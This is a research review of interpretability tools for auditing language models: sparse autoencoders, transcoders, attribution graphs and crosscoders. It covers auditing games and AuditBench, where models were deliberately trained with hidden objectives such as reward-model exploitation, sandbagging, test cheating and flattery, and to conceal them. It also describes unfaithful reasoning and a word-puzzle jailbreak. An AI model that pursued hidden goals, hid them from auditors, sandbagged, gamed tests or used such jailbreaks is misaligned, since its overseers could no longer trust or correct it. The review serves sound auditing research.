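Four blue teams investigated the model with different levels of access to it and to a representative sample of its training data. One team got no training data. After a period of open-ended investigation, the red team told them about one of the 52 behaviours. Each team then had to explain the root cause of that behaviour and list the other bad things the model did for the same reason. To win, a team had to say that the model exploited systematic errors in reward models and list all 52 behaviours.

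The teams chatted with the model and noted quirks, such as putting chocolate in a sushi recipe and explaining vaguely that it added depth of flavour. When they asked the model to rate its own personality, it gave itself 8.5 out of 10 for sycophancy. They also tried prefilling, which means writing the start of the model's answer and letting it continue. When they prefilled a private note with the words "As I plan my response, I should remember not to mention", the model sometimes went on to mention reward models. Some teams also used SAEs.

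Three of the four teams won. All three found the small part of the training data that described the biases, and could then get the full list by reading the documents or by asking the model for everything it knew about biases in reward models. The fourth team, which had no access to the training data, failed. Anthropic called access to the data crucial, though the teams also differed in their access to the model, so the game doesn't isolate the effect of the data. The company warned against drawing strong conclusions from how four teams did on one model, and noted that there may be no small set of documents that fully explains a real flaw.

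### From a prompt to the training documents

The best team used an SAE to find the documents that the red team had used to teach the model about biases in reward models. This took one researcher 90 minutes. The team first ran the model on sentences such as "The assistant is an AI model with potentially concerning behaviors". It then went through the latents that were active on this text, reading the training samples that activated each one most, until it reached one whose top samples discussed the biases and came from the red team's documents.

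This success astonished Anthropic's researchers at first. The SAE seemed to have extracted hidden knowledge, information that the model uses but does not reveal. If so, auditors might be able to prompt any model to think about its motives and then check the active latents for signs of harmful ones.

The researchers later realised there was a simpler explanation. The team's prompt and the documents were both about an AI system with unintended behaviours, so a latent for that topic would be active on both, whatever the model's own objective was. To check this, the researchers tried semantic search, which ranks documents by how similar they are in meaning to a query. Given the same sentence as the query, semantic search found the documents just as well, without requiring access to the model's internals.

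An auditor with the training data and a rough idea of what to search for could have succeeded without the SAE, so the 90-minute win is not good evidence that an SAE can uncover a model's hidden objectives. Marks, the paper's first author, cited this result when he argued with Nanda over what strong baselines show.

### What semantic search misses

The result changes if the auditor doesn't know what to search for and has only noticed the model putting chocolate in an omelette. Searching the training data for text similar to the recipe only finds more recipes. When Anthropic's researchers instead listed the latents active while the model wrote the recipe, they found some for reward-model biases among the ones for food and cooking. They then switched the bias latents on and off and established that these latents were causing the model to add chocolate.

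With an SAE, an auditor can therefore start from an odd behaviour without guessing its cause. The auditor can also use the SAE to connect the documents to the behaviour, whereas semantic search only shows that the documents exist. But this is a single example from researchers who already knew the answer. An auditor who did not know it would have had to notice that the reward-model latents mattered more than the others on the list. Anthropic said the work did not show whether interpretability adds value to audits in practice.

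SAEs may be more useful when an auditor has access to a model's activations but not its training data, as an outside auditor might. Such an auditor could not run semantic search on the training data, but could still use an SAE and label its latents with some other large collection of text. The game provides no evidence that this would have been enough, since every winning team relied on the training data.

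Other methods can compete with SAEs in this situation. After the game, the researchers studied a wider range of techniques, including some that no team had used. One technique, which requires neither training data nor an SAE, was to make the model write the user's messages as well as its own replies. The model had learned to hide its objective when writing as the assistant, but this training did not fully carry over to the user's role. When writing as the user, it sometimes asked directly about the core of its own behaviour.

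### Automated auditors

People can play a given auditing game only once, because afterwards they know the answer, and it is hard to recruit enough experts to compare tools properly. In Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, from July 2025, AI agents replaced the human teams. One agent could chat with the model, analyse its training data and use interpretability tools. In one example, it used interpretability to hypothesise that the model recommended bottled water too often, then confirmed this with further tests.

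The agent won the original game in 13% of runs. It tended to fixate on its early hypotheses, so the researchers ran many agents in parallel and pooled their findings, which raised the win rate to 42%. They reported that interpretability tools and semantic search were both key to winning.

This is evidence in favour of interpretability tools, but only in the game that had already suited them. The researchers also developed the agent on this game, which they acknowledged could make the results unrepresentative. They added that agents sometimes fail in ways that people would not, such as losing track of a long investigation, so a tool that helps an agent may not help a human auditor as much.

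Auditors may also decide that an SAE is too much work to try. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) describes a game in which a blue team looked for models that deliberately underperform on tests. The team did not use SAEs because training one for each model would have taken a lot of time and effort. After the game, the researchers tried a public SAE from Goodfire, an interpretability company, on two of the sandbagging models. Goodfire had trained the SAE for Llama 3.3 70B, and both models were fine-tuned versions of it. The researchers mostly kept to methods the blue team could have used, such as reading the most active latents. They remained largely divided on how useful SAEs would have been, even though they already knew that both models were sandbagging.

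A forum post, *43 SAE features differentiate concealment from confession*, looked for signs of concealment itself in a deceptive model that Anthropic had released publicly. It compared the model's activations when the model hid something with those when it confessed. Forty-three latents differed, even after correction for the number of latents tested. However, the effect disappeared when the comparison averaged over whole conversations instead of just the model's replies. Some of the 43 latents also reflected language patterns the model had before its deceptive training. An auditor would find it hard to repeat the comparison on a model that never confesses.

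### AuditBench

Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) ran a much larger test, *AuditBench*, in which they trained 56 models with hidden behaviours and compared 13 sets of auditing tools on them. Marks and Conmy, who had argued over the DeepMind results, are both co-authors.

The models are versions of Llama 3.3 70B that play a fictional assistant called PRISM-4. Each has one of 14 hidden behaviours. Some, such as flattering the user, appear in almost every conversation, while others, such as subtly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions, appear only in particular contexts.

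The team made four versions of the model for each behaviour by combining two ways of teaching the behaviour with two ways of training the model to hide it. Half of the models learned from 3,000 conversations in which an assistant showed the behaviour, mixed with 3,000 ordinary ones. The other half learned from 40,000 synthetic documents that described evaluations of PRISM-4 and the behaviour they had supposedly revealed, much as the model in the 2025 game had learned about reward models. Sheshadri and colleagues reported in a blog post that, before the models were trained to hide the behaviour, the document-trained ones confessed on about 51% of test prompts and the conversation-trained ones on about 9%.

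To teach concealment, the team instructed a version of Claude to play PRISM-4 with the hidden behaviour, collected answers in which it confessed, and had another model rewrite them without the confession. The team then trained half of the 56 models on the rewritten answers by ordinary supervised fine-tuning. It trained the rest with a method called KTO, which also treats the original confessions as examples of what not to say. The KTO models confessed less often.

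The auditor was an agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5. In every run it could chat with the target model and write system prompts for it, and in most runs it also had one extra tool. After generating 25,000 tokens, it had to give 10 guesses about the hidden behaviour. A run counted as a success if a separate model judged at least one guess correct. The team ran each set of tools 16 times on each of the 56 models, for 896 runs per set.

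For the SAE tool, the team ran each target model on 50 generic questions meant to probe for hidden behaviour and recorded its activations at layer 50. They used Goodfire's SAE and its existing latent descriptions to list the 50 most active latents at each token. Haiku then removed latents that only concerned things like syntax, and dropped any token whose remaining latents had no common theme. The agent received the remaining list but had no access to the training data, so AuditBench tests whether the SAE helps an auditor who lacks that data, which the 2025 game had left open.

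The SAE tool provided little benefit on any type of model. With chat alone, the agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs. The best tools were black-box tools, which need no access to the model's internals. With these tools, a second model wrote 20 or 100 varied inputs at a time, and the agent read all the target's responses. The success rate was 58.0% when the target continued raw text outside the chat format, 53.2% when it wrote the user's messages, and 51.6% when it continued prefilled answers. When the agent had to write the inputs for these methods itself, it did no better than with chat alone. Much of the gain therefore came from trying a large variety of inputs, which the agent did not do on its own.

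The five tools that read or change activations helped most with document-trained models that had learned concealment through ordinary fine-tuning, raising the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. On the KTO models, they lowered it by 3 to 4 percentage points.

The SAE helped most clearly on one of the easier models, which was trained to be sceptical of AI regulation when specific laws came up. Using chat alone, the agent identified this in 1 of 16 runs. With the SAE tool it succeeded in 8, because latents about AI governance and criticism of government led it to ask about AI policy. But it succeeded in 14 runs with an activation oracle, a language model that describes another model's activations in words, and in 15 each with prefilling and text completion, when a second model wrote the inputs.

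In other cases the SAE produced a good clue and the agent failed to use it. One model had learned to cheat on impossible programming problems by writing code that returned the expected test results. The SAE output included a directly relevant latent, "competitive programming problem input/output format specifications", but the agents asked general questions about puzzles and coding and never tested for cheating. Sheshadri and colleagues call this a tool-to-agent gap. They found it with other tools too, and thought it might narrow as agents become more capable. A relevant latent is much harder to pick out of a long list before the answer is known.

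### How fair the comparison was

AuditBench tested SAEs under less than ideal conditions. Goodfire had trained its SAE on the original Llama model, so the SAE might have no latent for something the model learned only in fine-tuning. The agent also saw latents from a fixed set of questions. It could not check which latents were active during a particular odd response, or switch them off to see what changed. Both steps had worked in the omelette example, where semantic search failed.

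In another respect, the conditions favoured tools that read activations, because the team had trained the models to resist prompts and prefills but not to hide anything in their activations. One commenter on the LessWrong post about *AuditBench* said they had expected this to hurt the black-box tools more. They saw the better performance of those tools as a meaningful reason to expect less from interpretability in audits. Another commenter largely agreed but thought the result was mostly evidence against today's methods, since people have explored only a small part of what is possible with access to a model's internals.

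The black-box tools also had much of their success on the easier models. Text completion with varied inputs succeeded over 80% of the time on document-trained models, probably because the format resembles their training data. On models trained on conversations and then with KTO, no tool beat chat alone by more than 2.1 percentage points. If real models resemble these, none of the tools in AuditBench would add much. Sheshadri and colleagues said they did not know which of their models best approximate future ones. They also noted that narrow fine-tuning changes only a small part of a model's representations, which may make these behaviours easier to find than more widely spread ones.

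### Behaviour that nobody planted

In *Would This Change Your Answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) studied odd behaviours that no one had trained into the models. The agents already knew the behaviour and had to work out its cause, so the experiment was not an auditing game. The researchers included Marks and Kantamneni, who was a lead author of the probing study.

CHIVE is an automated pipeline that samples 30 responses from a model to each of many prompts and flags anything unexpected. An agent then looks for the cause by running 5 to 15 experiments. In each one, it changes the prompt, samples new responses and measures how often the behaviour still occurs. For example, one of Google's Gemma models made a mistake in code that generated random numbers, apparently because the function's parameter names were misleading. If that explanation is right, renaming the parameters should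 prevent the mistake.

The researchers used the results of these experiments as test questions for other agents, most of which ran on Claude Opus 4.8. Each agent saw a transcript, a description of the behaviour and a proposed change to the prompt, and had to estimate how likely the change was to affect the behaviour. Some agents could also make five calls to a tool that reads the model's activations. The tool was an SAE, an activation oracle or a natural-language autoencoder, which also describes activations in words. They chose these three because each had helped in earlier auditing games.

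None of the tools improved the predictions over reading the transcript alone. This held for two target models and three families of predictor, even when the researchers tried to make better use of the tools, both by hand and automatically. The tools helped in some cases, including the random-number one, where the natural-language autoencoder showed that the model was treating the parameters as a minimum and a maximum. In others, their output lacked the relevant information or misled the agent. Most of the time, the output included both the relevant part of the prompt and the behaviour, which the agent could already see in the transcript, but it almost never indicated that one caused the other.

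The agents could only read activations, whereas the evidence about the omelette had come from changing them. The experiment therefore suggests that a list of active latents is weak evidence of a cause on its own, but it does not show that SAEs are useless for finding causes. Karvonen and colleagues also note that most of the behaviours they studied were simple, such as coding mistakes, and that the tools may work better on more sophisticated ones. Anthropic mostly uses such tools in its pre-release audits, where the question is often what a model believed rather than how a different prompt would have changed its behaviour. The researchers say that even in these audits, a claim about belief often implies one about cause. For example, learning that a model thought it was allowed to bypass a permission check is reassuring only if the model would otherwise have respected the check. They recommend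 testing such claims by changing the prompt or the activations where possible, and treating the tools' output as only suggestive until then.

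## March to May 2025: Anthropic's transcoders and attribution graphs

On 27 March 2025, the same month that Google DeepMind's team deprioritised SAE research, Anthropic published two long papers based on a related tool, the transcoder. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey et al., 2025) described a method for tracing how a model computes its next token. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku, then Anthropic's lightweight production model. These papers don't really answer the probing results, because they use sparse dictionaries for a different task, working out how a model gets from a prompt to its output.

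### From states to computations

An SAE lists the latents that are active at one layer. SAEs might show "Dallas" and "capital" at an early layer and "Austin" at a later one, but not how the first two led to the third. The MLPs in between are nonlinear, which makes it hard to determine how much each earlier latent contributed. For example, if a neuron computes ReLU(A + B − 1) and A and B are both 1, its output is 1. Removing either input reduces the output to 0, so each seems to be responsible for all of it.

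A transcoder reads the input of an MLP and predicts the MLP's output. In the notation used earlier for SAEs, the loss given in *Transcoder-based Circuit Analysis for Interpretable Single-Cell Foundation Models* (2025) is:

loss = ‖MLP(x) − ŷ‖² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + f₃ + …)

An SAE reconstructs *x*, while a transcoder predicts the MLP's output from *x*, so the transcoder's latents can replace the MLP's neurons. In the example, a latent for "A and B together" would receive 1 from A and 1 from B, and these contributions add up. The nonlinearity remains, but it is now inside a unit that people can hopefully interpret.

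However, a transcoder that reproduces an MLP's outputs may not compute them in the same way. The 2026 review *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* warns that a transcoder can look clear and predict well while relying on shortcuts that the original model does not use. Much of the later criticism of Anthropic's method concerns this mismatch.

### Cross-layer transcoders

With a separate transcoder for each layer, the same concept tends to recur across layers. On the prompt *Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:*, Ameisen and colleagues found a seven-step chain of Copenhagen latents, each activating the next. They therefore used a cross-layer transcoder (CLT), in which each latent reads the residual stream at one layer and can write to the MLP outputs of that layer and every later one.

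If xₖ is the residual stream that layer *k* reads, the strengths of the latents in that layer are:

fₖ = JumpReLU(Eₖxₖ)

Eₖ is the encoder matrix for layer *k*, and JumpReLU is the threshold rule described earlier. The prediction for the MLP output at layer *m* adds up contributions from the latents in that layer and all earlier ones:

ŷₘ = D₁ₘf₁ + D₂ₘf₂ + … + Dₘₘfₘ

D₁ₘ is the decoder matrix from the latents in layer 1 to the MLP output in layer *m*, and so on. A latent in layer 1 of an 18-layer model can therefore have up to 18 decoder directions. Training adds up the squared prediction errors for all the layers and includes a penalty for each active latent:

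λ tanh(c‖dᵢ‖fᵢ)

Here ‖dᵢ‖ is the length of the vector formed by joining all the latent's decoder directions, and *c* is a constant the researchers choose. The tanh function levels off at 1, so a very strong latent adds hardly more to the penalty than a fairly strong one. This reduces the pressure that causes shrinkage under an L1 penalty.

Anthropic trained CLTs with up to 10 million latents for a small 18-layer research model and up to 30 million for Haiku. Ameisen and colleagues estimated that training a CLT with 5 million latents for the open model Gemma 2 9B would take about 3,800 hours on a single Nvidia H100.

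In return, the CLT gives shorter explanations. For one example prompt, the average path from input to output had 2.3 steps with the CLT and 3.7 with per-layer transcoders. But the CLT may omit steps that the original model takes. In the per-layer version of the Copenhagen example, Copenhagen latents activated a Denmark latent, and latents for the two then reinforced each other over several layers. The CLT omits this reinforcement, so if it also happens in the original model, the CLT's explanation is wrong about how the model works.

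### Building an attribution graph

An attribution graph is a diagram showing which latents raised or lowered other latents, and the output, on one prompt. To build one, the researchers start with a *replacement model*, in which the CLT's predictions replace all the MLP outputs. This model makes errors, and errors in early layers cause more in later layers.

For a particular prompt, they correct these mistakes with a *local replacement model*. At every token and layer, they add an error term equal to the difference between the true MLP output and the CLT's prediction. They also freeze two things at their values in the original model: the attention patterns, which are the weights that determine how much each token takes from each earlier one, and the scaling factors that keep activations at a stable size. Because these changes guarantee that the local replacement model gives exactly the same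 output as the original on that prompt, the match doesn't show that the two work the same way inside.

The graph has nodes for the active latents, the input tokens, the error terms and the likeliest next tokens. Because the researchers have frozen everything nonlinear between the latents, the direct effect of one latent on another is a simple product:

edge = activation of the source latent × weight between the two latents

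Suppose a "Dallas" latent in layer 1 has an activation of 4. It writes in the direction (0.5, 0) at layer 1 and (0.3, 0.2) at layer 2. A "Texas" latent in layer 3 has the encoder direction (1, 0.5). By the time layer 3 reads the residual stream, the two decoder directions have added up to (0.8, 0.2), and the weight is the dot product of this with the encoder direction:

0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.9

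The edge is therefore 4 × 0.9 = 3.6. If a second latent contributes −1.1 and an error node contributes 0.5, the total input to "Texas" is 3.0. This exceeds the latent's threshold of 2, so it activates at 3.0, and the three contributions in the graph add up to its full activation. This example omits the frozen scaling factors, which would multiply each contribution.

If "Texas" is active on a later token than "Dallas", an attention head has to carry the signal to that token. If the head copies the vector unchanged with an attention weight of 0.25, the edge would be 3.6 × 0.25 = 0.9, but the graph would not show why the attention weight had that value.

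The graph for a short prompt can have millions of edges, so the researchers prune it. They ignore the signs of the edges and scale each node's inputs to sum to 1. If "Dallas" provides half of the input to "Texas", and "Texas" provides 40% of the input to the output "Austin", the path through "Texas" adds 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2 to the influence of "Dallas" on the answer. The researchers add up all such paths to rank the nodes by influence, then keep the top nodes that together account for about 80% of the total. This usually cuts the number of nodes by a factor of 10 and the number of edges by a factor of 500.

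Even a pruned graph can have hundreds of nodes, so the researchers group latents with similar roles by hand into *supernodes*. In one example, the model completes the prompt *The National Digital Analytics Group (N* with "DAG". Three latents responded to the word "Digital" in different contexts, and the researchers combined them into one supernode because all that mattered for this prompt was that the word begins with D.

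The finished graph is only a hypothesis about the original model, so the researchers test it by changing latents in that model. For example, when they reversed the activation of the "Digital" supernode, the latents for saying "DA" became weaker. But some of these tests are nearly certain to succeed because, with attention frozen, the direct effect of one latent on the next is built into the weights. The researchers learn more from checking whether the effect continues along the chain as predicted and changes the model's output.

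### From Dallas to Austin

Haiku completes *Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is* with "Austin". Lindsey and colleagues found evidence that it identifies the state as Texas and then retrieves the capital, and that it also uses a memorised link between Dallas and Austin. In the graph, "Dallas" latents activated "Texas" latents, which combined with latents for saying a capital to promote "Austin". The graph also showed a direct connection from "Dallas" to "Austin".

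When the researchers suppressed the "Dallas" latents, the "Texas" ones weakened, the latents for saying a capital hardly changed, and the model named other state capitals. They then replaced the "Texas" latents with the "California" latents from a similar prompt about Oakland, and the model answered "Sacramento". This is good evidence that the model uses the intermediate step, since a memorised link between Dallas and Austin could not have produced that answer.

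In the graphs for rhyming poems, latents for possible rhymes, such as "rabbit", were often active before Haiku began the line. This also surprised the researchers, who had expected the model to write one word at a time and look for a rhyme only at the end of the line. When they substituted a different planned word, the model ended the line with it in 70% of a sample of 25 poems. Nanda still thought sparse dictionaries might be useful for unexpected discoveries like this one. However, the researchers found planned words in only about half of the poems they examined, perhaps because the CLT had missed some or because the model does not always plan.

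### Unfaithful reasoning, a jailbreak and a hidden objective

**Unfaithful reasoning.** Models often write out their reasoning before they answer, and safety researchers want to know whether it reflects what the model did. Haiku could calculate the square root of 0.64, and the graph showed it using the square root of 64. It could not calculate the cosine of 23,423. When a user asked for five times this cosine and suggested the answer was 4, Haiku wrote that the cosine was 0.8. In the graph, latents for 4 and for dividing by 5 promoted the 0.8, so the model had worked backwards from the user's suggested answer while presenting its reasoning as a forward calculation.

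Suppressing these latents made 0.8 less likely, and when the researchers changed the suggested answer, the written reasoning changed to match it. But they had picked a prompt where they already suspected this would happen. The graph also could not show why the model used the hint, because that depended on attention.

The researchers studied a jailbreak that disguised a request for weapon-making instructions as a word puzzle. Haiku had to spell the weapon's name from the first letters of the words in a phrase, then explain how to make the weapon. It spelled the name and started to comply, then refused at the start of the next sentence. In the graph, a separate group of latents promoted each letter, and nothing combined the letters into the idea of the weapon until the model had written the word. Even then, latents for harmful requests stayed mostly weak until the model had restated the request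 in its own answer.

To test this, Lindsey and colleagues activated a latent associated with making the weapon as soon as the name appeared, at ten times its later strength. This could make the model refuse immediately. Reaching the end of a sentence also seemed to matter, since latents for starting a new one promoted the "However" that began the refusal. Again, much of this effect ran through attention and so was missing from the graph.

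Lindsey and colleagues also examined Anthropic's auditing-game model, whose hidden objective was to exploit supposed biases in reward models. They trained a CLT on pretraining text and the invented documents that described those biases. One latent fired almost only on text about the biases, yet it was also active on all 100 short chat prompts they tried. When they removed the chat formatting, it was active on only one. The model seemed to associate the biases with its role as the assistant, whatever the subject of the conversation.

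One of the biases was a preference for poems that end with an extra verse about the poem itself. The red team had never trained the model to add one. When the researchers suppressed several latents related to the biases, the probability of the model starting such a verse fell from about 48% to 12%. Much of the chocolate habit had become automatic, in that ordinary cooking latents promoted chocolate more strongly than the bias latents did. Suppressing the bias latents still changed the model's suggested soup ingredient from chocolate to vegetables.

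Unlike the blue teams, Lindsey and colleagues already knew the objective and searched for latents that matched it. Their result explains how the objective affects the model's answers, which a list of active latents cannot do, but it does not show that an auditor could have found the objective this way.

### What the graphs leave out

These are the cases where the method worked. Lindsey and colleagues said their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that even for those prompts the graphs explained only a small part of what the model was doing.

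The replacement model without error terms gives some idea of how much the CLT misses. For the 18-layer research model, the replacement with the largest CLT predicted the same next token as the original on about 50% of test prompts. These prompts were harder than average because the researchers had left out cases where the original was wrong or more than 80% confident. The CLT's average reconstruction error was about 11.5%, with 88 latents active per token. For Haiku, the error was 21.7%, even with 235 latents active per token.

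The cross-layer transcoder's reconstruction error appears in the graphs as error nodes, which feed into other nodes but have no inputs or interpretation of their own. In one case, Haiku refused a request for password-stealing software that the user had written in garbled spelling. Nearly all the important nodes on the garbled words were error nodes, so the researchers could not trace how the model had recognised the request. The transcoder's training data probably contained little text like this. The failure matters for safety research because unusual prompts are often the ones researchers care about most.

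Frozen attention can hide the main step in a computation even when the CLT works well. Ameisen and colleagues gave Haiku a multiple-choice question about the year World War II ended, and it correctly chose option B. The graph attributed this answer to a latent that fires on text after the letter B. It did not show how the model identified 1945 as the right year, because that step affected the answer by directing attention to option B. The researchers found latents that seemed to mark correct answers, and interventions showed that these mattered, but they did not find them through the graph. They called explaining attention one of the most important problems for future work.

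The graphs also include only active latents, although an inactive latent can matter just as much. Haiku has "can't answer" latents that seem to be active by default in a chat, and latents for well-known people suppress them. To explain why the model made up an answer, a researcher may need to know why the "can't answer" latents were inactive, but a standard graph leaves them out. Lindsey and colleagues found these latents by comparing a question about Michael Jordan with one about an invented person.

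A CLT doesn't get rid of feature splitting either. Ameisen and colleagues collected twelve prompts that Haiku completes with "during" and looked for a latent that was active on all of them, but found none. The more latents a CLT had, the narrower they tended to be, so it is hard to tell from two graphs whether the model uses the same mechanism in both.

To test whether the graphs describe the original model, Ameisen and colleagues removed latents one at a time on 20 prompts and compared the effect on later latents with the influence the graph assigned. The rank correlation was 0.72, where 1 would mean the graph ordered the effects perfectly. They also made the same change in the local replacement model and in the original. One layer later, the effects in the two models pointed in similar directions (cosine similarity was about 0.8, where 1 means the same direction), but the differences grew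 considerably over further layers. The graphs are therefore more reliable about nearby steps than about long chains.

Lindsey and colleagues warned against exaggerating how ready the method was for safety audits. It might catch a problem by luck, but there was a very significant chance that it would miss one. An audit that found nothing would be only slight evidence that a model was safe, which falls far short of enumerative safety. But they also said that when a graph worked, a trained person could often spot the key mechanism within ten minutes, although checking it took longer.

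### The open-source release

On 29 May 2025 Anthropic released a library for making attribution graphs on open-weight models, announced in *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025). Michael Hanna and Mateusz Piotrowski wrote it in the Anthropic Fellows programme, with Ameisen and Lindsey as mentors. Users can trace a model's computation on a prompt, label and group the latents, and test hypotheses by changing the latents' activations. Decode Research built a version for Neuronpedia that needs no programming.

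The first examples used Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B. For Gemma, the library relied on transcoders that DeepMind had trained for Gemma Scope, and DeepMind released more in December 2025. With the library, outsiders could check the method on models they had full access to, which they could not do with Haiku. Anthropic later used attribution graphs in some of its pre-release audits.

Later projects worked on several of the problems that Ameisen and colleagues had listed. Few groups had the software to train a CLT, and *CLT-Forge* (2026) provided an open library for training them and building graphs. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) automated the grouping of latents into supernodes, a partly subjective step that the Anthropic team had done by hand. It also compared each intervention with one on random latents from outside the labelled groups, using the same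 number of latents in each layer. If changing the "Texas" latents affects the answer but changing the random ones doesn't, the effect is unlikely to come just from disturbing that many latents.

Latents in CLTs are difficult to test one by one. *Prune, Interpret, Evaluate* (2026) found that removing a single latent usually had no effect, because other latents had much the same function. On average, only about 185 latents in Gemma 2 2B and 255 in Llama 3.2 1B had any effect when removed, so ranking by this effect was random for the rest. Methods that used gradients, which estimate the effect of a small change, worked better. The finding that removing single latents usually has no effect supports Anthropic's practice of changing whole supernodes, but it also makes claims about individual latents harder to check.

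Other papers used attribution graphs and transcoders for new purposes. *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph* (2025) looked for patterns in the shape of a graph that could distinguish sound reasoning steps from faulty ones. A reliable pattern would let a program check many steps without anyone interpreting each graph. *DifFRACT* (2026) replaced 32 MLPs at once with transcoders in FLUX.1, an image-generation model.

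### Neurons in place of transcoders

The most direct challenge came in October 2026, when Shabalin and Piotrowski asked in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* what transcoders add to the MLP neurons a model already has. Piotrowski had helped develop the circuit-tracing library and by then worked at Anthropic. Transcoders are usually trained because neurons are polysemantic, but Arora and colleagues (2026), whom Shabalin and Piotrowski cite, had found that circuits made of neurons could sometimes be as sparse and faithful as circuits made of learned latents.

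Shabalin and Piotrowski studied 13 public transcoders for Gemma, Qwen and Llama models. They called a latent a "neuron feature" if the direction it reads and the direction it writes both closely matched those of a single neuron. These latents were a minority of each dictionary, but they were active far more often than the rest. In the late layers of the Gemma 3 models, they made up 58% to 83% of all latent activations. In most of the transcoders, they also made up at least 40% of the late-layer nodes in attribution graphs.

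The remaining latents looked less reliable. When the researchers trained the same transcoder twice from different random starting points, most latents appeared in only one run. Even with a million latents, only about 22,000 appeared in both. That is slightly more than the layer's 20,480 neurons, counting each neuron's positive and negative activity separately, so the larger dictionary had found few additional stable latents.

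They also compared how the transcoder and the real MLP respond to a tiny change in their input. The transcoder in one Gemma layer scored about 0.3, where 1 is a perfect match. The neuron features alone scored the same, while all the other latents together scored about 0.05. A latent may therefore improve the reconstruction without corresponding to anything the MLP does.

This conflicts with one of the original arguments for CLTs. Ameisen and colleagues had found that keeping only a model's most active neurons worked much worse than using transcoders. Shabalin and Piotrowski got the same result at first. They then trained a single linear correction for the output of the remaining neurons. With this correction, the model's predictions stayed closer to the original than they did with transcoders, even though the neurons still reconstructed the MLP's output less accurately.

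The evidence against the cross-layer design is weaker. In two public CLTs, the latents that wrote most strongly to later layers tended to be least like any neuron. Since the neuron features in the other transcoders were the faithful ones, Shabalin and Piotrowski suggested that the cross-layer connections might not be faithful to the model. They described this as preliminary, and the argument is indirect because they did not test whether those connections were wrong.

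Transcoders did have some advantages over neurons. They were much better at representing specific two-word phrases. The best-matching transcoder latent actually fired on the phrase in about 76% of cases, compared with almost none for neurons. Gemma 3 4B had no neuron just for "red" and instead used three that each responded to several things. Transcoder latents combined two to four neurons into a cleaner "red" unit, though the researchers were unsure whether the model itself uses units like these. Neurons were about as easy to interpret as transcoder latents at their strongest activations, but became harder when weaker activations were included.

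The Haiku results do not depend only on how well the CLT matches the MLPs, because Lindsey and colleagues also intervened in the original model. Replacing the "Texas" latents with "California" ones made the model answer "Sacramento", and that result holds even if the latents are close copies of neurons. Shabalin and Piotrowski did not test faithfulness under interventions, and their models had at most 27 billion parameters. Their criticism also weakens the case for transcoders more than the case for attribution graphs. Ameisen and colleagues had said from the start that researchers could build the graphs from neurons, and Shabalin and Piotrowski did so, finding neurons related to distress in Gemma 3 27B. But their neuron graphs left more of the computation unexplained than graphs built with Gemma Scope transcoders of similar sparsity.

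## April 2025 onward: crosscoders for comparing a model before and after fine-tuning

An attribution graph explains only one prompt, and a dictionary for a whole model misses much of what the model represents. Model diffing is a smaller task than explaining a whole model, because researchers try to explain only what fine-tuning changed. In March 2025, Smith and colleagues listed it among the DeepMind team's next goals, but in the same post they were sceptical of crosscoders, the sparse dictionaries best suited to it. A paper published in April identified serious faults in crosscoders and largely fixed them. Nanda, who leads the DeepMind team, supervised the project and is a co-author.

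### Why fine-tuning is a good target

Pretraining produces a base model, which can only continue text. Fine-tuning turns it into a chatbot or an agent, usually with far less computing power than pretraining. Minder, Dumas and colleagues therefore expect the changes to be limited, and so easier to understand than the full model (*Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, 2025). Fine-tuning may also introduce many of the behaviours that worry safety researchers. It often makes models sycophantic, for example, and reinforcement learning on long tasks could reward a model for deceiving people.

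The idea of comparing two versions of a model is older than SAEs. According to *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing* (Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues, 2024), a team at OpenAI that included Chris Olah described it in 2018. Lindsey and colleagues compare it to code review, in which programmers read the changes since the last version instead of the whole program. If an earlier model seemed safe, a reviewer might be able to concentrate on what is new.

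### One dictionary for two models

One could train a separate SAE on each model and compare the two lists of latents, but it would be hard to tell which latents correspond. A crosscoder avoids this by learning a single list for both. For each token, let *x* be the base model's activation at some layer and *y* the fine-tuned model's activation at the same layer. The encoder reads both and computes one strength for each latent:

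fᵢ = ReLU(uᵢ · x + vᵢ · y + bᵢ)

Each latent has two decoder directions, pᵢ for the base model and qᵢ for the fine-tuned one. Leaving out the constant vectors, the reconstructions are:

x̂ = f₁p₁ + f₂p₂ + …

ŷ = f₁q₁ + f₂q₂ + …

Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues, in *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing*, a 2025 update from Anthropic, give the loss as:

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + ‖y − ŷ‖² + λ[f₁(‖p₁‖ + ‖q₁‖) + f₂(‖p₂‖ + ‖q₂‖) + …]

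The penalty adds the lengths of a latent's directions in the two models, which encourages latents that belong to only one model. Suppose a latent's direction has length 1 in the fine-tuned model and 0.1 in the base model. Shrinking the shorter direction to zero lowers the sum from 1.1 to 1, which reduces the penalty by 0.1 for each unit of latent strength. If the penalty instead used the length of the two directions joined into one vector, which is about 1.005, the reduction would be only about 0.005.

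After training, researchers compare the two lengths. Minder and colleagues use this score:

½ × [(‖q‖ − ‖p‖) / (the larger of ‖p‖ and ‖q‖) + 1]

A score of 0 means only the base model uses the latent, 0.5 means both models use it equally, and 1 means only the fine-tuned model uses it. Their fine-tuned model is a chatbot, so they call latents that score above 0.9 "chat-only".

Lindsey and colleagues introduced the method in October 2024, in what they called a preliminary note. They trained a crosscoder with a million latents on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet and its base model. The latents fell into three obvious groups. Between four and five thousand were specific to each model, and nearly all the rest were shared. Some of the latents specific to the base model represented conversations unlike the ones Claude is trained to have. But the team had cherry-picked its examples, and most of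 the model-specific latents were not easy to interpret.

Mishra-Sharma and colleagues found that model-specific latents fired about ten times as often as shared ones, frequently in unrelated contexts. They could reproduce the difference in frequency with artificial data only when the crosscoder had too few latents to represent every concept separately. A shared latent incurs twice the penalty but reduces the error in both models, so its net benefit is double that of a model-specific latent. When latents are scarce, a model-specific one has to represent several concepts to be as useful as a shared one.

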